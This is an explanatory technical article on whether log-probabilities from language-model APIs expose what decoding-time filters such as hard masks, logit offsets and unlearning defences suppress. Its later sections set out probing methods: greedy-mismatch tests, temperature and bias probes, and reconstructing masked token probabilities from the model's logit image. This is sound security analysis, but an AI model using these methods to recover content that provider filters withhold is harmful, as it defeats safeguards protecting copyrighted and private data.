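# Do log-probabilities returned by an API reveal what a decoding-time filter suppresses?

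## What are log-probabilities, and where does a decoding-time filter act?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a sampling program picks the next token. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of that probability. Many APIs, the interfaces that let outside software send requests to a hosted model, return some of these log-probabilities, or logprobs, with the text. Developers use them to judge how confident a model is in an answer or to rank several answers.

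A company that hosts a model may also want to keep certain content out of the text, such as a passage from a copyrighted novel or somebody's private data. One way to do this is with a decoding-time filter, a rule or auxiliary model that changes next-token scores during generation without changing the main model's weights. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for making language models "unlearn" training data, classes such filters as suppression rather than removal because the content stays in the model. If the main model still assigns the suppressed content a high probability, and the API reports the main model's probabilities, the log-probabilities may reveal what the filter took out. Whether they do depends on where in the generation step the filter acts, at what point the API records the log-probabilities, and how much an observer hopes to learn from them.

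### One generation step

The last stage of nearly all current language models has the same form, which Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, set out as the starting point for their attacks. A neural network reads the text so far and condenses it into a hidden state $h$, a list of $d$ numbers. A fixed matrix $W$, with one row for each of the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary, turns the hidden state into a list of $v$ scores:

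$$\ell = Wh$$

These scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

For their cost estimates, Finlayson and colleagues assumed a model resembling OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The 100,000 logits therefore always lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, which the researchers call the model's image.

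Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p_i = \ell_i - \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

The second term is the same for every token at a given step, so a log-probability is a logit minus a shared constant. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities therefore equals the difference between their logits, and adding the same number to every logit changes no probabilities. Most inferences about filters rely on these two facts.

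A vocabulary of five tokens is enough to show the arithmetic:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.592 | −0.524 |
| B | 2 | 0.218 | −1.524 |
| C | 1 | 0.080 | −2.524 |
| D | 1 | 0.080 | −2.524 |
| E | 0 | 0.029 | −3.524 |

A log-probability is never positive, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the token. The shared constant here is 3.524, the logarithm of the sum of the five exponentials.

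Between the logits and the choice of a token, a serving program can make a good many adjustments. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, documents its order of operations. Leaving out some minor steps, it goes like this:

1. If the user has asked for log-probabilities, vLLM by default computes them now, from the untouched logits.
2. It applies an allow-list of tokens, if there is one, by setting every other token's logit to minus infinity. It then excludes any listed "bad words".
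3. It adds the logit bias, a user's own adjustments to chosen tokens.
4. It applies penalties, such as those for repetition.
5. It divides the logits by the temperature.
6. It truncates the distribution by top-k or top-p sampling.
7. It draws a token from what is left.

In software of this kind, the natural place for a decoding-time filter is a logits processor, which vLLM's guide *Logits Processors* describes as a component that transforms the model's logits before the softmax. Only some processors can change which token has the highest score, and a filter that suppresses a likely token must be one of them. Otherwise greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, would still emit the forbidden token.

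By default, vLLM returns raw log-probabilities, which it takes at the start of this sequence, before the filter acts. Log-probabilities taken after all the adjustments are called processed log-probabilities.

An observer can mistake the effects of temperature, top-k sampling and top-p sampling for those of a filter. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution. A temperature of 2 halves the five logits and lowers A's probability from 0.592 to 0.390. Top-k sampling limits the draw to the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, only A and B remain, and rescaling gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. (A top-k list, by contrast, is the k most likely tokens that an API returns with their log-probabilities.) Top-p sampling limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.8, that set is again A and B, whose probabilities sum to 0.810.

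Logit bias is a small filter that the user controls. According to OpenAI's API reference, the user can assign chosen tokens a value from −100 to 100, which the API adds to each token's logit before sampling. OpenAI's help page says that a bias of −100 will "in most cases" block the token. That qualification is correct, because the bias lowers the token's probability without making it zero. In the five-token example, a bias of −100 takes A's logit from 3 to −97 and leaves A with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small for A ever to be drawn in practice.

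### Hard masks and forbidden phrases

A hard mask sets the probability of chosen tokens to exactly zero and rescales the rest. Write $S$ for the set of masked tokens and $m$ for the suppressed mass, the total probability that the unfiltered model gave them. Then

$$p'_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad p'_i = \frac{p_i}{1-m} \ \text{ for all other tokens.}$$

Setting the logits of the tokens in $S$ to minus infinity before the softmax has the same result. If the filter masks A, the suppressed mass is 0.592. Dividing the other probabilities by the remaining 0.408 gives 0.534 for B, 0.197 each for C and D, and 0.072 for E. These probabilities all increase by the same factor, so their ratios don't change.

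The mask also changes which tokens truncation removes. Without the mask, top-p sampling at 0.8 would keep only A and B. With A masked, it needs B, C and D to reach the threshold, and it drops E. A and E then both have zero probability, A because of the filter and E because of an ordinary sampling setting.

A fixed list of masked tokens is a crude tool, because a harmless sentence may need the same words. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, built a filter that works out its targets afresh for every prompt. A small classifier first decides whether the prompt concerns material that the model ought to forget. If it does, the program finds the closest match in a store of forbidden answers and extracts the key phrases from it. The model then generates by beam search, a procedure that extends several candidate continuations side by side and keeps the best-scoring ones instead of drawing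 at random. Every candidate carries a cost:

$$\text{cost} = -\log P(\text{next token}) + \text{penalty}$$

An infinite penalty eliminates a candidate. The filter applies one if the end of the candidate matches a forbidden phrase, and in the setting that Deng and colleagues used, even a one-token overlap counts as a match. It also applies one if the candidate's last word is too close in meaning to a forbidden phrase. A separate model converts the word and the phrase into vectors, and the cut-off is a cosine similarity of 0.5. Below the cut-off, the word gets a finite penalty proportional to the similarity.

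Taking the exponential of GUARD's negative cost gives $P \times e^{-\text{penalty}}$. An infinite penalty multiplies a token's probability by zero, as the simple mask does, while a finite one multiplies it by some fraction. GUARD does not rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, since beam search needs only a ranking. The formula for a hard mask therefore describes which tokens GUARD eliminates but not the scores of those that remain. A provider that put this filter behind an API would have to decide which numbers to report as log-probabilities.

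Deng and colleagues tested the filter on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model that had learned the answers. Overlap between the model's replies and the forbidden answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.985 to 0.391. A model that had never seen those answers scored 0.408. The overlap rose to 0.497 when the researchers switched off matching by meaning, but only to 0.424 when they switched off phrase matching. Matching by meaning therefore contributed more than phrase matching, which makes it harder to infer the filter's targets from its effects, because some of the tokens it eliminates will appear in no forbidden phrase.

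### Logit offsets

A logit offset adds a finite amount $\delta_i$ to each token's logit, usually a negative amount for unwanted tokens. After the softmax this comes to

$$p'_i \propto p_i \, e^{\delta_i}$$

Subtracting 2 from A's logit in the example lowers A's probability from 0.592 to 0.164, the same as C's and D's, and raises B's to 0.447. A remains in the distribution, so an observer who looks for missing tokens won't find any.

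The difficulty is in choosing the offsets, and two methods from 2024 get them from auxiliary models. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use a pair of small models that start out as identical copies. Training changes one copy, so that the combined system stops giving the unwanted answers, and the other stays as it was. At each step the system computes

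$$\ell' = \ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{tuned}} - \ell_{\text{untuned}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, the main model's value for each token gets multiplied by the ratio of the tuned copy's probability to the untuned copy's, raised to the power $\alpha$. If training has cut a token to a tenth of its former probability in the small model, then with $\alpha = 1$ the main model's probability for it also drops to a tenth, before rescaling. On unrelated prompts the two copies should agree, the ratio should be close to one, and the main model's output should come through nearly unchanged.

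On TOFU, Huang and colleagues trained the small model in several ways, two of which look almost equally effective judged by the generated text alone. Gradient ascent, which directly lowers the likelihood of the unwanted answers, reduced overlap with those answers from 95.6 to 38.6 on a scale of 100. Relabelling, which trains the small model to say that it lacks the information, reduced it to 36.3. But the probability that the filtered system gave to those answers fell from 98.3 to 15.2 with gradient ascent and only to 91.5 with relabelling. The relabelled system had stopped producing the answers but still gave them almost the same probability, so even probabilities read after an offset filter can retain most of what the filter keeps out of the text.

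Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, need one auxiliary model instead of two. They call the method unlearning from logit difference. An assistant model learns the unwanted documents and as little else as possible, and the system subtracts its logits from the main model's:

$$\ell' = \ell_{\text{main}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{assistant}}$$

Ji and colleagues use the example of making a model forget Isaac Newton. Given the beginning of a sentence about what Newton was famous for being, the main model and the assistant both score "physicist" highly, and the subtraction lowers that score. Given the same sentence about Aristotle, the assistant should score every token equally, and subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the assistant's scores are slightly uneven, the subtraction will slightly shift the probabilities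 on prompts unrelated to Newton. The assistant must also share the main model's vocabulary, which Ji and colleagues ensure by building it from the main model's first layers.

The two kinds of filter can also work together. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared defences against reproducing copyrighted text. One defence adapted contrastive decoding, which subtracts one model's scores from another's. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five public-domain novels until it predicted 99.9% of the tokens correctly. They then subtracted the logits of a smaller specialist model, trained on the same novels, from the Llama model's, at strengths λ of 2, 4 and 8. To keep the text fluent, they added a hard mask that removed every token whose probability in the Llama model was less than a tenth of the top token's.

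In the five-token example, the mask's cut-off is 0.059, so E drops out. Suppose the specialist gives A a logit of 2 and the others 0. With λ = 2, A's logit falls from 3 to −1, and the final probabilities are 0.028 for A, 0.560 for B, and 0.206 each for C and D. The protected token A stays on the list with a low probability. This design gives zero probability to tokens that the main model rated as unlikely, in this case E, which has nothing to do with the protected text.

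The combined filter was weak. Without any defence, 26.3% of the words in the reference passages reappeared in long verbatim runs. The figure fell to 20.3% at λ = 2 and only to 19.2% at λ = 8. Alshehyari and colleagues attribute the plateau to the mask, and a short derivation shows how the mask can produce it. If the main model gives its top token a probability above 10/11 (about 0.909), all the other tokens share less than 1/11, so none of them can reach a tenth of the top token's probability and the mask removes them all. The top token is then the only one left, and it is chosen however large the subtraction. A model that has memorised a novel will be that confident at many positions, and the filter will let the protected text through there.

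### Filters that leave token scores alone

Other defences do not change the scores. Ren and colleagues describe a system of four agents in which one drafts a response, another produces redacted versions, a third rates these, and the last composes the final text. The drafting model uses its ordinary distribution throughout. One of the other defences in the *CopyShield* comparison acts before generation begins. A classifier reads the hidden state at the model's twentieth layer and, if it detects protected material, replaces the whole response with a fixed refusal. It blocked 87% of the prompts asking for a continuation of one of the novels and 16% of the harmless factual questions.

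When a check of this sort lets a response through, the log-probabilities are the same as they would have been without the check. When it blocks a response, the refusal is easy to spot in the text, without any log-probabilities. Deng and colleagues included an output-filtering baseline in their TOFU tests, and its overlap with the forbidden answers was exactly zero, compared with 0.408 for the model that had never learned them. The rest of the question therefore concerns hard masks and logit offsets, whose effects a reader may miss from the text alone.

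### What an observer could recover

To say that log-probabilities "reveal" what a filter suppresses can mean at least four things:

- that a filter acted at a given step;
- which tokens it removed;
- how much probability those tokens had;
- the full text that the model would have written without the filter.

In the five-token example, these are, in order, the fact that the distribution is not the model's own, the identity of A, the number 0.592, and the sentence that would have begun with A. A logit offset removes no tokens, so the middle two items become which tokens' scores the filter changed and by how much. The list is not strictly ordered by difficulty, because someone who knows B's probability before and after a hard mask can work out the suppressed mass without knowing which token was A.

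An observer may need only one step to detect that a filter acted. Any value that the unfiltered model could not have produced is enough, provided that the observer can rule out temperature, truncation and the other ordinary adjustments. Identifying which tokens the filter removed is harder. In the earlier example with top-p sampling, A and E both ended up at zero, and the zeros alone don't show whether the filter or the sampler removed each token.

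Recovering the text is a much bigger job, because a log-probability describes one step and a text is a long chain of them. The probability that a model gives to a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ after a prompt $x$ is a product of step-by-step probabilities:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it. Once the filter has masked A and the sampler has drawn B, the next distribution describes what follows B, and the response doesn't show what would have followed A. To learn that, the observer needs the model to score a context that already contains A, and the filter may act again at the next step.

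Errors also build up. The continuations that Alshehyari and colleagues tried to suppress were 200 tokens long. If an observer could identify the suppressed token 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 200 right would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000.

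## Which distribution does an API return, the one before the filter or the one after it?

Suppose a provider masks token A in the five-token example, and a user asks the API for log-probabilities. The values returned depend on the reading point, the moment in the generation step when the server records them. If the server records them before the filter acts, A tops the list at −0.524, a probability of 0.592, even though the server can never draw it. If the server records them afterwards, B tops the list and A's log-probability is minus infinity, so a list of only the top few tokens omits A.

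| Token | Raw | Processed, A masked | Processed, A's logit lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.524 | −∞ | −1.806 |
| B | −1.524 | −0.627 | −0.806 |
| C | −2.524 | −1.627 | −1.806 |
| D | −2.524 | −1.627 | −1.806 |
| E | −3.524 | −2.627 | −2.806 |

If the API returns raw log-probabilities, an observer can read off A's unfiltered probability directly. But these values alone don't reveal a filter, because they would be the same whether the provider had installed a hard mask, a logit offset or nothing at all. The observer can detect a filter only from a mismatch between these values and the tokens the server draws.

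Under greedy decoding, a single step can be enough to detect a change in the scores. If the list puts token A first but the response contains token B at that position, something changed the scores after the API recorded the log-probabilities and before it chose the token. The observer still has to rule out penalties or logit bias in the request, as well as a near-tie that a rounding error could reverse.

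Under random sampling, the observer has to repeat the request. At a temperature of 1 and without truncation, the unfiltered model would draw A 59.2% of the time, so the chance of ten independent draws without A is 0.408¹⁰, or about 1 in 7,900. Less likely tokens require more draws; for a token with a probability of 0.01, it takes 459 draws before the chance of never seeing it falls below 1%. A logit offset is harder to detect than a mask, since A would still appear in about 16 of every 100 draws, compared with the 59 that the raw values predict. These figures are derived from the example, and an observer can use them without knowing the filter's design.

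### vLLM returns unfiltered values by default

Anyone who runs a vLLM server can choose whether it returns values from before or after filtering by setting the start-up flag `--logprobs-mode`. According to the guide to vLLM's current engine, V1, the default is `raw_logprobs`, while `processed_logprobs` returns log-probabilities computed after all the processors, temperature, top-k and top-p have been applied. `raw_logits` and `processed_logits` return logits from the same two points.

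The source code of vLLM's sampler, the component that picks the next token, matches this description. In the default mode, the sampler stores the log-probabilities separately because later steps overwrite the logits.

A provider's own filter is one of those later steps. Under V1, the provider installs a custom logits processor for the whole server at start-up. vLLM also supplies an adapter that lets a processor treat each request differently, or leave it alone, based on the prompt and the tokens generated so far. A filter that picks new targets for every prompt, as GUARD does, could use the same information. The processor runs after the sampler has stored the raw log-probabilities and before it computes the processed ones. It follows from the code that a provider that adds such a filter, offers log-probabilities and does not change the flag will return A at the top of the list.

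According to a comment in vLLM's code, the previous engine, V0, took log-probabilities from the logits it used for sampling, after penalties and temperature, so they would have reflected any filter that affected the draw. V1 takes them at the beginning, before this processing. V1 also dropped V0's per-request logits processors, so a provider moving to the new engine might have had to rewrite its filter, but doing so would not have drawn attention to the change in log-probabilities. A could then have appeared in the returned list, where it had previously been hidden, even though the filter still suppressed the same tokens.

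The processed setting has changed too. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a post on vLLM's user forum, a developer reported that version 0.10.2 exported processed log-probabilities after temperature scaling and truncation. Until then, the developer's team, which used vLLM for reinforcement learning, had maintained a custom sampler to get log-probabilities after temperature scaling. The post is one user's reading of the code, but it agrees with the current guide. An observer who knows only that a provider runs vLLM can't tell which distribution the API returns, because that depends on both the version and the flag.

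In the processed setting, vLLM skips temperature and truncation when every request in a batch uses greedy decoding. It still applies logit bias, penalties and any custom processor that can change the top token before computing the returned values, so those values include the effect of a filter that masks A. Because ordinary truncation then adds no zeros of its own, a greedy request can show the filter's effect more clearly than one that uses random sampling.

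"Raw" refers only to the logits as they arrive at the sampler. A provider that combines two models' scores, as in the logit-offset methods, could do so in a processor or in the model code that runs earlier. If it does so in the model code, the sampler receives logits that already contain the offset, and the default mode returns filtered values labeled as raw log-probabilities.

### Chosen tokens and prompt tokens

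For each generated token, vLLM returns the k highest log-probabilities and adds the sampled token's own value if it is not among them, so the mismatch is visible even when k is 1. In the raw setting with A masked, a greedy request for one log-probability would return A at −0.524 and the sampled token, B, at −1.524. The sampler also computes the sampled token's rank in the full vocabulary, which would be 2 here, whereas a greedy choice without the mask would rank first.

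Besides a top-k list, the sampler can return log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary or for a set of tokens that the caller names. vLLM built the second option for a scoring service. If a provider exposed it in processed mode, a user could request the log-probability of A and receive minus infinity. In the example, that would show that A had been excluded, but the user would still need to determine whether the filter or truncation had excluded it.

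Both vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models on its chips, can also return log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt. The user supplies those tokens, so the server does not draw them. A filter that acts only when the server draws a token would therefore not change their log-probabilities, which could be unfiltered even where those for the response are processed. This is an inference from how generation works, and a provider could apply the filter to the prompt as well. Where the prompt's log-probabilities are unfiltered, a user could put A in the prompt to see what would have followed it, but would still have to supply every earlier token of the suppressed text.

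### TensorRT-LLM lets each request choose

TensorRT-LLM has a similar option with two modes, according to *SamplingParams*, a documentation page hosted on Mintlify rather than NVIDIA's own site. `RAW`, the default, returns log-probabilities from the model's output, while `PROCESSED` returns them after temperature, top-k and top-p are applied.

That description leaves out custom filters. NVIDIA's *Sampling* explains that a developer can add one as a logits processor. If the processor runs before temperature, as most of vLLM's do, processed log-probabilities will include its effects. Despite its name, the raw mode might include them too. NVIDIA's sample processor overwrites the logits in place, so software that computed "raw" values from the same array after the processor had run would return filtered ones. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, the official description of the log-probability option,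 gives only the number of tokens returned and their identifiers, not the point at which the values are read. A provider that relies on either mode to hide or show a filter's effects would have to test it.

The two programs also differ in who can change the setting. In vLLM, the operator sets it with a server flag. In TensorRT-LLM, it is a sampling parameter sent with each request, like temperature. A hosted service does not have to let customers set every parameter, but if it exposed this one, a customer could send the same prompt in both modes and compare the filtered distribution with an unfiltered one. TensorRT-LLM also has a separate option to return the logits of generated tokens, which a provider would need to consider for the same reason.

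### Which commercial APIs return log-probabilities

Outside users seldom know what software providers run or how they have configured it. Many APIs return no log-probabilities at all, so the question doesn't arise for them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made the widest count in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), using the models available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API providers. They sent a one-letter prompt to 813 endpoints, each of which is one model served by one provider, and asked for a single token. Of the 710 endpoints that answered correctly, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities when the researchers repeated the request with that option switched on.

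The percentage is a share of endpoints, so a popular open-weight model that many companies host counts many times. This makes it weak evidence of how much of the world's API traffic comes with log-probabilities. A one-token test can also miss an endpoint that supports the feature. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on September 24, 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models had begun to reject these requests through OpenRouter and to require an output limit of at least 16 tokens. OpenAI's own API continued to accept one-token requests.

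The endpoints that returned log-probabilities included all the available xAI models, several OpenAI models and open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for changes. The table shows the list lengths they measured and the number of endpoints they monitored.

| Provider | Tokens in the returned list | Endpoints monitored |
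|---|---|---|
| Azure | 5 | 4 |
| Fireworks | 5 | 14 |
| xAI | 8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 20 | 1 |
| Chutes, Crusoe, Hyperbolic, Lambda and Nebius | 20 | 137 |

List length depends on the provider as well as the model. Azure and OpenAI both served versions of GPT-4o, but Azure's lists had 5 tokens and OpenAI's had 20. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten monitored providers. The survey includes Google's Gemma models, but anyone can host those, so the results for them do not show what Google's own API returns.

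These measurements are from 2025, and providers revise such limits. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial the company has since archived, gave a maximum of 5 tokens per position, while Chauvin and colleagues later received 20.

The survey also cannot show whether an API returns log-probabilities from before or after the filter. The researchers made their requests at a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. Without truncation, penalties or logit bias, raw and processed log-probabilities are then identical unless a filter has acted, so an API returning either kind would have passed the test.

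### What OpenAI's log-probabilities include

The definition of a log-probability in OpenAI's tutorial fits values from either before or after a filter, but the tutorial's printed results are more informative. Its code sets the temperature to 0 by default. In one example, GPT-4o mini completes a sentence about a television show, and the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 61.94%, 17.75% and 5.08%.

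These numbers add up to 84.77%, so the API had not rescaled the probabilities to make the returned list sum to one. They also cannot be the softmax's limit as temperature falls to 0, because the top token would then have a probability of 100%. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI recorded the values before applying temperature. The example still doesn't show whether a filter would appear in the returned values, because software often handles a temperature of 0 as a separate case, and vLLM's processed mode would also return a spread of probabilities for a purely greedy batch.

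Logit bias offers another way to investigate at which stage an API reads its log-probabilities. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user stated that the bias no longer affects the returned log-probabilities. The user described this as a defence against people lowering the top tokens one after another to extract the values of further tokens. Providers had reason to prevent this after researchers showed in 2024 that log-probabilities could leak details of a model's architecture.

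The user posted a test in which a model had to choose a document type at random from ten. The request gave "blog" a bias of −100 and "article" a bias of −5. The API reported 67.7% for "article" and 32.0% for "blog", so the reported values did not include the bias. If they had, the unbiased model would have favoured "blog" over "article" by a factor of about 10⁴¹, which is far too large for a random choice.

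That would mean the API records log-probabilities before applying logit bias, but the bias may not have been working. The same user found that the model still produced "blog" when asked for it directly, despite the −100 bias, and later wrote that the bias took effect only if the request set neither temperature nor top-p. If the bias never reached the sampler, the log-probabilities would be unchanged wherever the API recorded them. The thread supports the claim that the reported values excluded the requested bias, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI's servers record log-probabilities before or after applying the bias.

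The user also claimed that OpenAI leaves special tokens, such as the one that begins a function call, out of the reported distribution and rescales the rest. The thread contains no supporting measurement, and the 30% in the user's example is hypothetical. If the claim is right, the API returns a distribution that differs from both the model's and the sampler's. Leaving out a token with a probability of 0.30 and rescaling would divide every other probability by 0.70, exactly as a hard mask would if it suppressed tokens with a total probability of 0.30. An observer who compared the result with an unfiltered distribution could mistake this reporting convention for a content filter.

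### Testing an undocumented API

If the answer isn't in the documentation, a user can learn part of it by changing settings whose effects are known. In the five-token example, the raw log-probabilities of B and C differ by 1. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would reduce the difference to 0.5 in processed log-probabilities but leave it at 1 in raw ones. A logit bias of 1 on C would eliminate the difference in values recorded after the bias. Reported values can vary between identical requests, as Chauvin and colleagues observed with GPT-4.1, so it is better to compare averages over repeated requests. A temperature of 0 is a poor choice for this test because of the special handling described above.

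What the result implies about a filter depends on the order of operations:

| Where the API records its values | Change with temperature? | Include the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the filter and temperature | No | No |
| After the filter, before temperature | No | Yes |
| After both | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that the filter acts before temperature, as a custom filter that can change the top token does in vLLM. Log-probabilities that change with temperature must then include the filter's effect, while those that don't could come from either of the first two rows. A test with logit bias may not distinguish those rows, because a provider could apply its own filter, record the log-probabilities and only then add the user's bias.

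A mismatch under greedy decoding can sometimes show whether the API returns log-probabilities from before or after the filter. If the API lists token A first but the server chooses B, with no penalties or bias in the request and no near-tie, the API recorded its values before whatever changed the choice. If the first token listed always matches the choice, the API may be returning filtered values, or the filter may have had nothing to suppress on those prompts.

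## What can be inferred from the filtered probabilities alone?

Suppose an API returns processed log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and the filter has masked A in the five-token example. The observer sees minus infinity for A and finite values for the other four tokens. If the request used no truncation, the observer can identify A as the masked token but cannot tell how likely it was before masking.

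### Why a hard mask conceals the suppressed mass

The proof takes two lines. Let $p'$ be the filtered distribution, $S$ the set of masked tokens and $m$ any number between 0 and 1. Construct a candidate for the unfiltered distribution by shrinking the survivors and giving the tokens in $S$ any positive probabilities that sum to $m$:

$$q_i = (1-m)\,p'_i \ \text{ for } i \notin S, \qquad \sum_{i \in S} q_i = m$$

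Masking $S$ in this candidate and rescaling gives $(1-m)\,p'_i/(1-m) = p'_i$, which is the observed output whatever the value of $m$.

The table shows three unfiltered distributions that all give the same output once the filter masks A.

| Token | Filtered output | Unfiltered, m = 0.1 | Unfiltered, m = 0.592 | Unfiltered, m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.100 | 0.592 | 0.900 |
| B | 0.534 | 0.481 | 0.218 | 0.053 |
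| C | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| D | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.072 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The observer can learn the ratios among the tokens the filter kept. B is 2.72 times as likely as C in every column, so it must have been 2.72 times as likely before the filter acted. But A, which the filter removed, could have been almost certain or very unlikely.

An exception arises if the provider masks A without rescaling. The four remaining probabilities then add up to 0.408, and the missing 0.592 is the suppressed mass. If several tokens were masked, the observer would learn only their total probability. This design is unusual because when a mask is applied before the softmax, the softmax automatically rescales the remaining probabilities. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) applies its mask before the softmax in a stress test that bans a model's most probable tokens to measure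 how well it performs without them.

If a filter adds offsets to the logits, the filtered probabilities constrain the unfiltered distribution even less. For any unfiltered distribution $p$ and any filtered distribution $p'$, the offsets $\delta_i = \log p'_i - \log p_i$ turn $p$ into $p'$. Without further assumptions, an observer therefore can't even tell whether a filter acted.

The usual shape of a next-token distribution gives little sign that a token is missing. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) shows that sorted logits fall roughly along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank. Keeping the top 500 logits and replacing the rest with a fitted line reproduced the distribution closely, with a mean Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero for identical distributions) of 0.008 across four model families. But the line describes the tail, and a filter usually has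 to remove tokens near the top. If the top token disappears, every other token moves up one rank, which shifts the line's prediction at rank 500 by only about 0.002 times its slope. A curve based on rank also contains no information about which token is missing.

### How the model image can restore a missing value

The proof above assumes that the unfiltered distribution can be any set of probabilities. A real model can't produce every distribution, because it computes all its logits from a hidden state much shorter than the logit vector. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) introduced this restriction as a limit on how well a model can represent language. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) used it to extract information from APIs.

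Since $\ell = Wh$ and $W$ has $d$ columns, every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns. The log-probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant shared across tokens, and subtracting the average log-probability from each value removes it. The adjusted log-probabilities therefore also lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions. Any $d$ outputs are enough to describe that space if none is a weighted sum of the others. Once the space is known, about $d$ values from a new output determine the rest of that output.

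This can be worked through by hand if the five tokens have the following rows in $W$ and the hidden state is (2, 1):

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Log-probability after masking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 3 | −∞ |
| B | (1, 0) | 2 | −0.627 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | −1.627 |
| D | (1, −1) | 1 | −1.627 |
| E | (0, 0) | 0 | −2.627 |

The observer knows the rows and the last column, but not the hidden state. E's logit is always 0, so subtracting E's log-probability from the others cancels the shared constant and leaves their logits. B's logit is 2 and C's is 1, which are the first and second numbers of the hidden state. A's row adds these two numbers, so A's logit was 3. A softmax over this logit and the four surviving ones gives A a probability of 0.592.

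The observer hasn't used D yet, so D can serve as a check. D's row predicts a logit of 2 − 1 = 1, which matches D minus E. A mismatch would mean that the observer had the wrong rows or that the filter had also changed some of the surviving scores.

The observer can do the same without knowing the rows. Suppose two other prompts, on which the filter did nothing, gave these differences from E's log-probability:

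| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Filtered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | masked |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The values for B and C fit only one combination of the two earlier outputs, 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. That combination gives 1 for D, as observed, and 3 for A.

Both versions needed three surviving tokens for a two-number hidden state, because one token has to serve as the reference. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) give the general count as $d+1$ log-probabilities for a hidden state of $d$ numbers. They also tested whether so few values retain the information in a full distribution. Their attack trains a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the log-probabilities that follow it. Using one generation step from Llama 2,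 the attack recovered 27.0% of prompts exactly from the compact set of values, while an older attack that used the full distribution recovered 26.6%, a difference well within the statistical error. The experiment involved no filter, but it supports the claim that roughly $d$ values are enough in a real model.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) had already used $W$ to find individual tokens whose probabilities might be wrong because of the bottleneck, including tokens that a simple probability threshold would misjudge.

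However, a single reported probability is no use for this purpose, because the restriction applies only to many tokens taken together. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a model with a hidden state of at least two numbers can give its top token any probability.

### What the observer needs

Reconstructing a masked value first requires knowing the model image. For an open-weight model, the observer can read $W$ from the published files. For a hosted model, the observer has to collect about $d$ full outputs that the filter has not touched, which takes many queries if the API returns short lists. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the output matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They recovered each matrix only up to an unknown linear transformation, but that would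 not prevent reconstruction, which needs only a set of outputs that spans the image.

Enough values must also survive the filter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the observer needs 4,097 suitable values, so a mask could remove 95% of the vocabulary and still leave enough. Ordinary truncation is a greater obstacle because top-p sampling often keeps only a handful of tokens, and a probability cut-off like the one in *CopyShield* can do the same. If only B and E survive in the example, the observer learns that the first number of the hidden state is 2 but learns nothing about the second, so A's logit could be anything.

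The surviving values must also be precise. Suppose C's row were (1, 0.01) instead of (0, 1), and the observer again worked from B, C and E. C's row would nearly match B's, and the observer would have to infer the second number of the hidden state from a difference of 0.01 between the two logits. A measurement error of 0.01 in that difference would change A's inferred logit by 1, which could put A's probability anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.75 with the other logits unchanged. Nazir and colleagues had a similar problem with real models. Their attack worked better with $d+100$ randomly chosen tokens than with the first $d$ in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first $d$ had nearly dependent rows.

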